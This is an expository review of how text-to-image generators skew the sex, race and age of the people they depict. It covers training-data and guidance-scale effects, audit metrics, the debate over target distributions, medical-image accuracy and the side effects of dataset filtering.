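# Descriptive and Aspirational Images of People in Text-to-Image Generators: How Corrections to Representation Work and Overshoot

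## How text-to-image generators depict people, and where the skew comes from

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces images from a written prompt. These models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and they tend to show some groups of people too often and others too rarely. Developers have tried to correct this, but some corrections have introduced new errors. Baum and Villasenor (2024) describe both kinds of failure in *Rendering misrepresentation*. They gave OpenAI's Dall-E 3 the prompt "a successful person" twenty times and got twenty pictures of what looked like young white men in business clothes. They also note that Meta's image tool had drawn criticism for racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers, and Google's Gemini for similar pictures of German soldiers in the Second World War.

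Under-diversification means that the images show fewer groups than the prompt leaves open, as when twenty images all show young white men. An image is over-diversified if it shows a group that the prompt or the facts rule out, such as a Black Founding Father. Overshoot is when a correction exceeds its numerical target, for example when a developer wants women in half of all pictures of doctors and ends up with 61%. Over-correction covers both over-diversification and overshoot. A diversity intervention is any change to data, model or prompt that aims to widen the range of people shown. For pictures of real events, demographic factuality is how well the people in the image match the documented sex or race of those who were there.

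Overshoot can only be judged against a target distribution, which is the share of each group that a developer, user or test designer wants a set of images to show. The target often comes from a reference population, such as US nurses or all adults worldwide. A descriptive depiction aims to match the facts about a real group, while an aspirational depiction shows a population as someone thinks it should be. A discriminatory depiction treats groups differently without good reason, so showing a difference between groups is not enough to make an image discriminatory.

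Audits of generated images count perceived attributes, meaning the sex, race or skin tone that a classifier or human rater reads from the image, because the people depicted have no sex or race that one could look up. Naik and Nushi (2023) use the word "perceived" for this reason in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*. Any percentage of "women" or "Black people" in an audit therefore reflects how often raters or classifiers perceived people that way, and it includes the classifiers' mistakes.

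Skewed defaults persisted in generators released after Dall-E 3. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) ran four bare prompts 400 times each on the late January 2026 versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, producing 3,200 images in all. The classifier labeled 96.4% of the people as white. On sex, the two generators skewed in opposite directions. Gemini produced 99% women for "a person", while GPT Image produced 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone". Most users would treat these phrases as interchangeable, so a single figure for a generator's skew doesn't mean much without the prompt.

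### From captioned pictures to a finished image

Text-to-image generators learn from captioned web images. The makers of the big commercial generators mostly keep their training data private, so much of what researchers know comes from LAION, a family of public datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled nearly 200 million people detected in one of these datasets. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women. White was the most common racial label at roughly 28%, four times the next most common, although the classifier found no clear cue for more than half of the people. The data is also skewed in which words appear with which people. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as their overall share would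 predict. Developers can intervene at this stage by filtering or reweighting the data, or by adding synthetic (model-generated) images.

When a user types a prompt, a text encoder converts it into a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion took its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions on a separate set of web data. Any associations CLIP learned from that data are therefore carried into the numbers before image generation begins. Developers can also adjust these numbers.

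The image starts as random noise. During training, the network received pictures with more and more noise mixed in and learned to estimate that noise. To generate an image, it works in reverse, removing a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by the encoded prompt. This takes from about twenty to a thousand steps. The prompt "an engineer" does not specify the engineer's sex, but a photorealistic picture will usually suggest one, and the network supplies it from the patterns it learned. Developers can intervene at this stage by retraining the network or steering the individual steps.

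A setting called guidance controls how hard the prompt pulls. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another with a blank prompt, and the program combines them:

guided estimate = blank estimate + *w* × (prompted estimate − blank estimate)

At *w* = 1 this returns the prompted estimate unchanged. Generators normally use values well above 1. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. A higher *w* makes images match the prompt more closely and look better, but it also makes them less varied.

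Two more steps happen outside the image model. In one, called prompt rewriting, a language model may change the prompt before the encoder receives it, often without the user seeing the change. Baum and Villasenor found that Dall-E 3 expanded "a group of rich people" into a long description that opened with "a diverse group", whereas in their tests "rich people" got no such addition. Even with the addition, slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed a visibly mixed group. The rewritten versions of "a successful person" contained nothing about race, sex or age, so the twenty white men came from the image model, though the tailored suits and office towers that the language model added may have contributed.

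Finally, a safety filter may withhold the finished picture, which can add its own skew. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports a test of Stable Diffusion's safety checker that used captions from real photographs as prompts. Women made up 35% of the original images but 51.6% of the cases that the checker flagged as unsafe. A product that blocks flagged images would therefore remove images of women disproportionately.

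### Why the output can be more lopsided than the data

Skewed training data produces skewed images, and Girrbach and colleagues have measured how closely one follows the other. For about two thousand social categories (such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner"), they compared the share of women in the matching LAION pictures with the share in Stable Diffusion's output. A linear fit accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories. Their results for race were inconclusive because the data held too few pictures of non-white people alongside the relevant words.

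*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) treats exaggeration of the skew in training data as typical of these models. But Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that part of the evidence for this compares generated images with real-world statistics, and that comparison cannot show whether the model amplified the skew in its data or just copied it.

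Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison with the training data itself. They took 62 occupations, generated 500 images for each of four prompts with Stable Diffusion, and looked up training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. Their measure is

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. Take engineers: 25% women in the training pictures, 10% in the output, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

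Most of that amplification depended on how people write captions. Captions tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics stated the person's sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A bare prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" therefore resembles the captions that don't mention sex, and among those captions only about 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated images. When Seshadri and colleagues dropped the captions that stated sex, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 when they also kept only captions worded much like the prompts, and it was 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

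On this evidence, the model learned its data fairly faithfully, and the exaggeration was an artefact of measurement. Users still encounter it, though, because they type bare prompts, which draw on exactly the part of the data where the default group dominates. The same experiment supports the point about open attributes: when a caption stated the sex, the generated image matched the training picture 98% of the time. The effect of captions and open prompts has therefore been tested directly, but only for sex and only on two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The text encoder's effect has not been tested this way. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate its contribution because CLIP's training data is not public.

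Guidance is the other possible source of the skew, because it can amplify a mild lean in the data. In the idealised case, each unit of *w* multiplies the odds between two groups by the same factor. Suppose a blank prompt gives men and women equally often, and an occupation prompt without extra guidance (*w* = 1) gives 60% men, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At *w* = 4 the odds become 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, or 84% men. At *w* = 7 they pass 17 to 1, or 94%.

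Real models do roughly this, though less neatly. Roos and colleagues trained small models on data with a known skew, including a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With the same trained model, the output was less skewed than the data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance. In Stable Diffusion they varied the number of denoising steps instead of guidance, and the share of lawyers shown as male ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, with more steps giving more men.

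Kim and colleagues did test guidance in full-size generators. They split the total bias into two parts, with *Q* for the share of a group in the output, *T* for its target share, and *w*₀ for a reference setting of the guidance:

total bias = [*Q*(*w*) − *Q*(*w*₀)] + [*Q*(*w*₀) − *T*]

The first bracket is guidance bias and the second is model bias. If the target is 50% women, and a model produces 30% at the reference guidance setting and 12% at the setting in use, guidance accounts for 18 points of the 38-point shortfall. On FLUX.2, changing only the guidance moved the share of women by 15.9 points on average across 33 occupations.

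The effect also differs by sex. In 25 occupations with US workforce figures, each tried with four prompt templates, raising the guidance on FLUX.2 increased the share of images showing the real-world majority sex in 96.2% of cases where that majority was male, but in only 39.6% where it was female. On Stable Diffusion 3 the gap was small, 75.0% against 70.8%. The proposed explanation is that the blank prompt itself leans towards women. On FLUX.2 the tipping point was about 63% women, and guidance pushed anything below it towards men. By the idealised arithmetic, an occupation that was 55% women at *w* = 1 would drop to about 31% at *w* = 4. When Kim and colleagues shifted the blank prompt towards men, the tipping point moved to 50% and the asymmetry shrank, which is decent evidence that the explanation is at least partly right.

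### A measure of distance from a population

To compare a whole set of groups at once, auditors often use total variation distance. For each group one takes the gap between its share in the images and its share in the reference population, ignores the sign, adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

Suppose an occupation is 60% White, 20% Black, 15% Hispanic and 5% Asian, and a generator returns images that are 85% White and 5% each Black, Hispanic and Asian. The gaps are 25, 15, 10 and 0 points, which sum to 50. The distance is half of that, 25 points or 0.25, meaning a quarter of the images would have to show someone from another group for the two distributions to match. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the distributions don't overlap.

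The score measures the size of a skew but not its direction. A generator that returned 35% White, 45% Black, 15% Hispanic and 5% Asian would also score 0.25. A correction can therefore overshoot by as much as the original skew and leave the score unchanged.

### How large the skew is

The first large audits date from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion amplified racial and sexual stereotypes even on simple, neutral prompts. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues compared generated images of workers with US labour statistics. Naik and Nushi did the same for 43 occupations and found that only eight occupations in DALL-E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion came within 5% of the real share of women.

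Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, made a finer-grained comparison. They asked three generators for images of a person with a given last name, from a given place or in a given job. They used 50 prompts of each type and generated 100 images per prompt, for a total of 15,000 images per generator. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign each face to a racial group, then compared each group's share with US census data for that surname, place or job. The mean distances between the generated and census shares were as follows.

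| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupation | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surname | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

So about three in ten images from the first two generators would have to change, and nearly half of those from Stable Diffusion. All three showed too few Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed the fewest, with 172 Black faces in 15,000, and its share of Black people was below the census figure on every prompt where the real share exceeded 5%. The generators did well on surnames with a strong national association, with "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim" all staying below 0.1.

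Some of the distance is noise, because with 100 images per prompt, even a generator that sampled perfectly from the census would be off by a few hundredths. The Hispanic label is even less reliable, since the human raters disagreed about it among themselves and Gemini applied it to many faces that the raters read as White. The prompts are also not a random sample, because the auditors picked names, places and jobs with high shares of each racial group.

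Stable Diffusion's poor score also needs qualification. The model generated a smaller share of White people than the census and, on many prompts, a larger share of Asian people, which Mucher and colleagues note is closer to the world's population than to that of the United States. It also produced the widest range of skin tones of the three.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues used the world population as their main reference in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, an audit from February 2026. They tested four Western and four Chinese models with a portrait prompt that named no group, then with each of six emotions added to it, generating 1,000 faces per model and condition, or 56,000 in total. On the neutral prompt, the distance from the world's racial mix ranged from 0.23 to 0.81. Three models returned more than 80% White faces, against a world share of around 11%, which is a rough figure because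 the study assigned most countries to a single racial group. Four models leaned heavily male, two returned over 80% women, and two were close to balanced. The age skew was the most uniform, with people aged 20 to 39 making up more than 80% of the faces in six of the eight models.

Shares of single attributes can hide gaps in their combinations. If age, sex and race were independent, Black women under 40 would be about 5.3% of the world's people, but they averaged 1.3% of the generated faces. Four models produced none, because they hardly drew Black people at all. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also underrepresented the combination itself, producing 0.6% young Black women when its own shares of young, female and Black faces would lead one to expect 2.3%.

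Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the age and race of the people depicted, as well as their expressions. Averaged over the models, "angry" cut the share of 20-to-39-year-olds from 80% to 40%, and "disgusted" raised the White share from 49% to 81%.

A model's country of origin explained little of the skew. Most of the Chinese models over-represented White faces much as the Western ones did. Prompting in Chinese did not fix this, and the White share rose in three of the four. The exception was Hunyuan, whose faces were about 90% Asian, which is far from the world's mix but matches China's almost exactly. Some Western models also looked much less skewed when Wei and colleagues compared them with the populations of the United States and Europe. The skew towards young adults remained whichever reference population they used.

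## Which distribution should the images follow?

In the audit by Wei and colleagues, the racial mix of Hunyuan's faces was far from the world's and almost identical to China's. Both comparisons are valid, so somebody has to choose the target distribution and can't do so from the facts alone.

### Two meanings of "discriminate"

To discriminate can mean to tell things apart or to treat people unjustly. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that research on fair language models often confuses the two and so counts any difference in how a model handles two groups as a fault. One of their counterexamples is the US military draft, which applies only to men. A model that denies this makes a factual error without making anyone's treatment fairer. They use the term difference awareness for the ability to recognise differences between groups where they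 matter.

Whether a difference matters depends on the question. Descriptive questions, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation, can be answered with facts. Normative questions are about what ought to happen, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Scoring answers to normative questions depends on values, which the people who write the test should state. Correlation questions don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. In a typical one, a language model completes the sentence "The woman worked as".

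Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models. A model could score perfectly on 32 of them while ignoring group differences. More than half used correlation questions, and only three both stated their goal and required the model to distinguish between groups.

Their own test has eight parts, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half. One legal question concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear at work. The shop may refuse a baseball cap but generally has to allow a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

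Take first the questions where group membership matters. Let *A* be the number of answers that pick the right group, *B* the number that pick the wrong one, and *C* the number that treat the groups alike. For the questions where membership should not matter, let *D* and *E* be the numbers of answers that single out one group or the other. The two metrics are

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

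Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 group-relevant questions correctly, and singles out a group in 200 of another 1,000 questions where it shouldn't. Its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that answers every group-relevant question correctly, but also singles out a group in all 1,000 of the others, scores 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

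Two of the models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored 0.95 or higher on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new metrics, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its DiffAware score in nearly every case. After that instruction, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation could answer that neither sex was.

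These models date from 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the normative half of the test on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. They suspect that the models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to judge relevance and answer in a single step. Having the model first decide whether group membership should count, and then answer, gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. However, giving a model the correct first-step judgment did not always improve its final answer, so the shortcut is probably not the whole explanation.

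All of this concerns text, but the division into descriptive, normative and correlation questions applies easily to images. A prompt for the US Founding Fathers is descriptive, and one for a poster meant to draw girls into engineering is normative. "A CEO" is a correlation prompt, as are most of the bare prompts that auditors use. The metrics are harder to apply, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without singling out a group but usually can't produce a realistic picture of one person without doing so. The scores also don't directly measure image models. They matter for products in which a language model rewrites the prompt, since a language model that doesn't distinguish between a Founding Father and a CEO may add the same diversity to both.

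### One request, three standards

In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) find three standards in the research for what a generator should return for a correlation prompt. Proportional equality means matching each group's real share. Uniform equality means showing each group equally often. Substantive equality, as they use the term, means promoting diversity by over-representing a group that is scarce in the role, often because institutions have kept it out.

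Their example is a request for ten pictures of CEOs. Women run about 10% of Fortune 500 companies, so one picture would show a woman if the images matched real shares, and five would if the shares were equal. For the third standard they show ten women, though any number above five would fit it.

Most users look at fewer than ten images. If each image is drawn independently and a share *p* of them should show women, the chance that four images contain no woman is (1 − *p*)⁴. With *p* = 0.1, that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The table adds a second real-world figure, the 33% share of women among all current US chief executives, and an arbitrary 70% as an example of over-representation.

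| Target | Share of women | Women in ten images, on average | Chance that four images show no woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune 500 CEOs | 10% | 1 | 66% |
| All US chief executives | 33% | about 3 | 20% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 5 | 6% |
| Over-representation | 70% | 7 | under 1% |

If a generator matched the Fortune 500 perfectly, with women making up 10% of its CEOs, about two-thirds of its four-image sets would show only men. Users who saw one of those sets would see no more women than if the generator never drew any. Distributing the women more evenly would hardly help. A 10% target allows an average of 0.4 women per set, so even if the developer never put two women in the same set, 60% of the sets would be all male.

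### What the statistics leave open

A single image can't show a distribution. If a user asks for one image of a CEO, the generator has to show a man or a woman, and either could be a real CEO. If it always chose the more typical person, it would show a man every time, which turns a 90% majority into 100%. A developer who wants the images to match reality has to build in some randomness and accept that many users will never see the overall distribution.

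The reference population is also a choice. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 33% figure, compares it with women's 49.8% share of US residents and the 50% share they would have if the categories were equal. A generator that drew 40% women would overshoot the 33% and Fortune 500 figures but fall short of the other two. The prompt "a CEO" doesn't specify which target applies.

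Even an undisputed statistic may reflect past discrimination. Zheng and colleagues point out that who holds a job today depends on education and training, barriers to entry and promotion, how firms hire, and discrimination. A single percentage combines the effects of these causes, so it can't show how much of a gap between groups is unjust, or which part of it a picture ought to reproduce.

The right distribution also depends on the purpose of the request, which users rarely state. Someone who types "a CEO" may want a record of who runs companies, a recognisable example for a slide, or an ideal for a careers poster. One remedy is to make the user choose. Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence whose pronoun has no gender. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a similar system for images, in which the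 user picks equal shares, the shares of a region or a distribution of their own. A language model then splits the prompt into versions such as a doctor with light, medium or dark skin. The system's "demographically neutral" option uses no outside statistics, but it still needs a target. Unless the user overrides it, that target is equal shares, which is itself one of the three standards.

Finally, a set of images can mislead even if no single image is false. An invented CEO has no true sex, so Zheng and colleagues hold that no single output can be an error. But over many outputs, some kinds of people may never appear, and that absence can matter. They tested written characters instead of images, prompting six language models 30 times each to create a CEO in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Those shares exceed every target mentioned so far except deliberate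 over-representation. They would count as a success only if someone had chosen over-representation as the aim and could defend it, and the outputs alone can't show whether anyone had.

### For and against real shares

Outsiders can check a target based on real shares by looking up the same figures. The developer also doesn't have to decide what society should look like. US participants in Richter and colleagues' experiment preferred, on average, images close to the shares they believed to be real.

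Another argument for accurate images is that they keep inequality visible. The philosopher Matthew Silk (2024) observes that an algorithm that produces no female CEOs reflects its training data, and that correcting the data can distort our understanding of society. If half the people in every picture of a boardroom are women, a viewer might reasonably conclude that companies no longer have a gender imbalance. Silk concludes that there is moral risk both in reflecting an ugly reality and in improving on it, but does not conclude that developers should leave biased data alone.

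Zheng and colleagues reply that measuring a population accurately does not show that images should follow it. Using workforce shares as the target makes fidelity to the present workforce the goal. Such fidelity suits a labour-market simulation or a historical reconstruction, but for an invented character it needs a separate defence, which developers and auditors seldom give.

Zheng and colleagues propose instead that the images follow the resident population of the place named in the prompt, whatever the job. They argue that "a CEO in the United States" presents someone as a member of American society, and that nothing in the role fixes that person's sex or religion, so each resident should get equal weight. They are open about the premises this argument needs. Someone who denies that a country's residents have any claim on how a CEO is pictured can reject the conclusion.

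An accurate picture may also do harm. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, recall Safiya Noble's 2013 finding that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. Those results roughly matched the American workforce. Engelmann and Susser argue that the results still strengthened an association between women and lower-status work, which makes a case for showing more variety than the facts support. They accept that there are reasonable arguments against doing so, including the loss of reliability and trust.

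Accuracy is harder to define for how members of a group look and live than for how many of them appear. People within a group disagree about what represents them, and the group's boundaries shift over time. If a developer asks members to rate images and averages their ratings, averaging hides the disagreement, and the developer still chooses whom to ask.

These objections defeat workforce statistics as an automatic default. They have much less force where the user wants to learn something about the workforce.

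### For and against equal shares

Equal shares fit an open prompt such as "a CEO" well, because it gives no reason to show one sex more often than the other. They also work where no statistics exist, such as on the sex of people who look out of windows. Richter and colleagues note that evaluations outside occupations tend to use a 50/50 target for this reason.

For sex, giving each category an equal share and matching a country's residents both lead to about half. For race, religion and sexual orientation, the two methods give different results. Equal shares treat categories as equals, and Zheng and colleagues object that this is different from treating people as equals. If one group makes up 90% of a population and another 10%, and each gets half of the images, the smaller group gets nine times as many images per person as the larger one.

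The outcome of an equal split also depends on the list of categories. If the list is White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, each group gets 25% of the images. If the list divides Asian into East Asian and South Asian, each of the five groups gets 20%, so the total share of Asian people rises from 25% to 40% even though the population hasn't changed.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much this matters with 51,840 texts from six language models, covering 12 places and six roles. For the main comparison, the prompts required a stated race, religion and sexual orientation for each character but let the model choose them. The researchers scored the texts with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 like total variation distance. The models scored between 0.508 and 0.606 against resident populations, a long way from the target. The same texts scored between 0.462 and 0.558 against equal categories.

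Those averages are similar for the two targets because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. For a given combination of place, role and attribute, switching the target changed the score by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. Between 12.8% and 40% of the results changed from pass to fail or the reverse, depending on where the researchers set the pass mark. A developer could change many of these results just by choosing a different target.

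Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and find that researchers use both equal and real-world shares as targets and leave them "largely undefended". They add that a generator can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly, for example by following the rest of the prompt less faithfully when it draws women. They also list failures such as pictures that joined white torsos to Black limbs. Counting the people from each group would not catch that, so some researchers also test whether image quality is equal across groups.

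### For and against over-representation

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) gives the fullest argument for looking beyond accuracy. An affordance is an action that something makes possible, as stairs make climbing possible for people who can walk. An aspirational affordance is a possible way of living that an image or story helps someone imagine.

The argument is roughly that people consider only a few of the many futures they could picture. Things they have frequently seen come to mind more easily, which tends to make them seem more likely. Pictures of who does which job can therefore influence which jobs a viewer thinks of as possible. Books, films and advertisements have long had this influence, but many people made them. A few companies now run the generators behind a growing share of such material, so an accidental pattern in one product can spread widely.

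On this view, even accurate images can limit people. Fazelpour and Magnani argue that endless repetition of pictures of women as carers narrows what a woman can imagine becoming, even if women do most of the caring work in a society and the pictures are flattering. An image's effect depends on the viewer's situation and existing beliefs, so they don't claim that it determines anyone's ambitions.

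That explains why a developer might go beyond real shares, but not why anyone would go beyond equal ones. One possible reason is to balance everything a person has seen, which requires new images to make up for old ones. Someone who has seen 100 pictures of CEOs, 10 of them women, and then sees 100 more at equal shares has seen 60 women in 200 pictures, or 30%. To bring the total to half, the new pictures would have to include 90 women. Richter and colleagues quote a similar proposal by Friedrich and colleagues to over-represent a group temporarily, for instance in advertisements, to raise awareness of bias. The word "temporarily" matters because the reason for the extra images disappears once the balance has changed.

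*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents the case for AI that helps people envision a better world, then raises the problem of legitimacy, since somebody has to decide what that world looks like. Zheng and colleagues turn this into a list of things a developer would have to state and defend: the objective, the groups concerned, the size of the adjustment and the basis for it, and which groups will appear less often as a result. Without these, "more diversity" is an intention with no defined target. Whether the extra images change anyone's beliefs or ambitions is a separate empirical question.

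An ideal can also be narrow. Fazelpour and Magnani imagine a careers tool that encourages girls to go into science by showing them successful women. If these women are all resilient high achievers who thrive among men, the tool shows more women but replaces one stereotype with another. A girl who wants to be a scientist but doesn't see herself in that type may be discouraged.

Fazelpour and Magnani also asked DALL-E for images of Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The pictures they show have holographic tablets, drones and green architecture, but the social rules are unchanged. Iranian schoolgirls had demanded an end to compulsory hijab in the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests, and the pictures do not show that future. This was an informal trial with a few images, and they do not present it as an audit, but it shows that a picture of the future can leave out what some of the people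 in it hope for. Other Iranians would reject the protesters' version, so a developer who corrected the image would also be taking a side.

Engelmann and Susser would instead judge a depiction by whether it helps or hinders adults in dealing with one another as peers. They take this test from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets all adults deal with one another this way. An image can pass the test without being accurate, and even an accurate one can fail if it helps keep a group in a lower position. This explains well why the same departure from the facts may be welcome in one place and objectionable in another. But the test doesn't produce a percentage, and Fraser says outright that no algorithm could calculate one. Engelmann and Susser leave it to public debate to decide when an idealised picture becomes a counter-productive distortion, and a developer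 has to ship a product before that debate ends. Richter and colleagues more modestly ask developers who depart from what users expect to say so and explain the values behind the choice.

### When accuracy has a job to do

Much of the disagreement shrinks once we know what an image is for. After Gemini's failure with historical pictures, a founder and former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team argued in Time that ethical design starts from foreseeable uses, including historical depictions. Gemini seemed instead to use a "one size fits all" approach.

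Medicine is a foreseeable use in which accuracy matters a lot. Lecturers put generated pictures of patients on their slides, and developers train other medical systems on such pictures, including systems that diagnose from photographs of faces. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate the pictures are. They used Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney to make 9,060 images of patients with 29 diseases. The prompt asked for a photo of the face of a patient with the named disease. Fourteen of the diseases mainly affect a particular age group, sex or population, and the other fifteen carry a social stigma.

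Two raters judged the perceived attributes of each patient, a third settled disagreements, and the team compared the results with epidemiological data. The team counted sex as accurate if the ratio of women to men was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one, and as wrong if it was off by more than a factor of three. Age, sex and race were all accurate only in Meta's images of patients with multiple sclerosis and of patients with liver cirrhosis. Midjourney got the defining characteristic right for nine of the fourteen diseases with a distinctive pattern, and Adobe for two.

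Adobe and Meta, and in part Midjourney, made some obvious errors, showing both men and women with diseases that affect only one sex, such as prostate cancer and eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Yet across all diseases, men made up 49% of Adobe's patients, close to the 52% in the real data, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have found almost nothing wrong with the sex ratio.

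The overall racial mix was also wrong. White people were 20% of the real patients in the pooled data, but 87% of the patients in Adobe's images, 78% in Midjourney's, 68% in Bing's and 28% in Meta's. Adobe's images varied too little in race, but too much in sex for diseases that only one sex can have. Wiegand and colleagues speculate that the error in sex came from measures against bias, which would make it over-diversification. They could not inspect the products, and a model that had learned too little about the diseases might make the same mistake. The images date from February and October 2024, so the figures are for older versions of these tools.

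A descriptive depiction is right for a lecture on who gets prostate cancer, and adding women to the pictures helps nobody. But the reference data came largely from global sources, and the patients in one city's hospital may look quite different. Melanoma mainly affects people of European descent, so slides that matched the real proportions of patients would show few with dark skin. Students need to recognise the disease on dark skin too, so a deck on diagnosis might reasonably show more of these patients than a deck on epidemiology. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that a generator could detect a medical prompt and ask whether the user wants the disease's characteristics represented accurately.

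By contrast, an aspirational image in an advertisement usually misleads hardly anyone. The advertiser is openly trying to make something attractive, and few people would assume that the people in a bank's poster are a sample of its customers. But a recruitment advertisement could mislead applicants if it showed a particular firm's boardroom full of women when the real board had none, because they may take the picture as information about that firm.

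Suppose a children's book shows twelve jobs, with one worker on each page, and in real life each job is 80% one sex. If the illustrator always drew the typical worker, each page would be believable, but the book would show nobody in a job done mostly by the other sex, making it more segregated than real life. Drawing at random from the real shares would put someone of the less common sex on two or three pages, on average. An illustrator who wanted children to feel that any of the jobs was open to them could put the less common sex on half the pages or more. This would not misstate any facts, because the workers are invented, whereas a page about a real pope would still have to show a man.

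## Changing the training data: filtering, reweighting and synthetic images

A generator learns what a nurse or a CEO looks like from its training images, so a developer who wants different people in the output can change those images. The developer can remove some, give some more weight during training, or add new ones. Each of these changes the mix of people the model learns from, even when the developer does it for another purpose.

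### What filters remove

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an early case from 2022, when the company filtered violent and sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training set of hundreds of millions of captioned images. Staff collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category, trained classifiers on them, and had people label the images that were hard to classify. They set the classifiers to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, even if that meant many false positives, because they reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual.

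To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator called GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, but its images also skewed further towards men. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, while the filtered copy showed almost only men. Filtering had also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased too.

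Those percentages look too small to explain the change in images of CEOs. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined mentions afterwards. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have magnified a small shift, but OpenAI's figures don't show which.

Dataset builders also filter for quality, and those filters also skew the data. One common method uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, then discards the pairs with low scores. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this method on a research collection of 12.8 billion pairs, of which the standard filter keeps 30%. The filter was more likely to discard data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these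 groups were already scarce, and filtering made the shortage worse.

Another filter predicts how much people would like the look of a picture. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset selected this way. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied the dataset's highest-rated subset, about 625,000 of 1.2 billion images. Researchers often use this subset to fine-tune generators. Images were more likely to be included if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. The subset had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 20 with "lesbian" or "lesbians" and none with "non-binary".

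A safety filter can disproportionately remove images of women while an aesthetic filter disproportionately keeps them, so nobody can predict the net effect from either filter alone. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports a similar split in text datasets, where filters for harmful content affect mentions of women most, while filters that favour text resembling high-quality documents mostly affect mentions of men.

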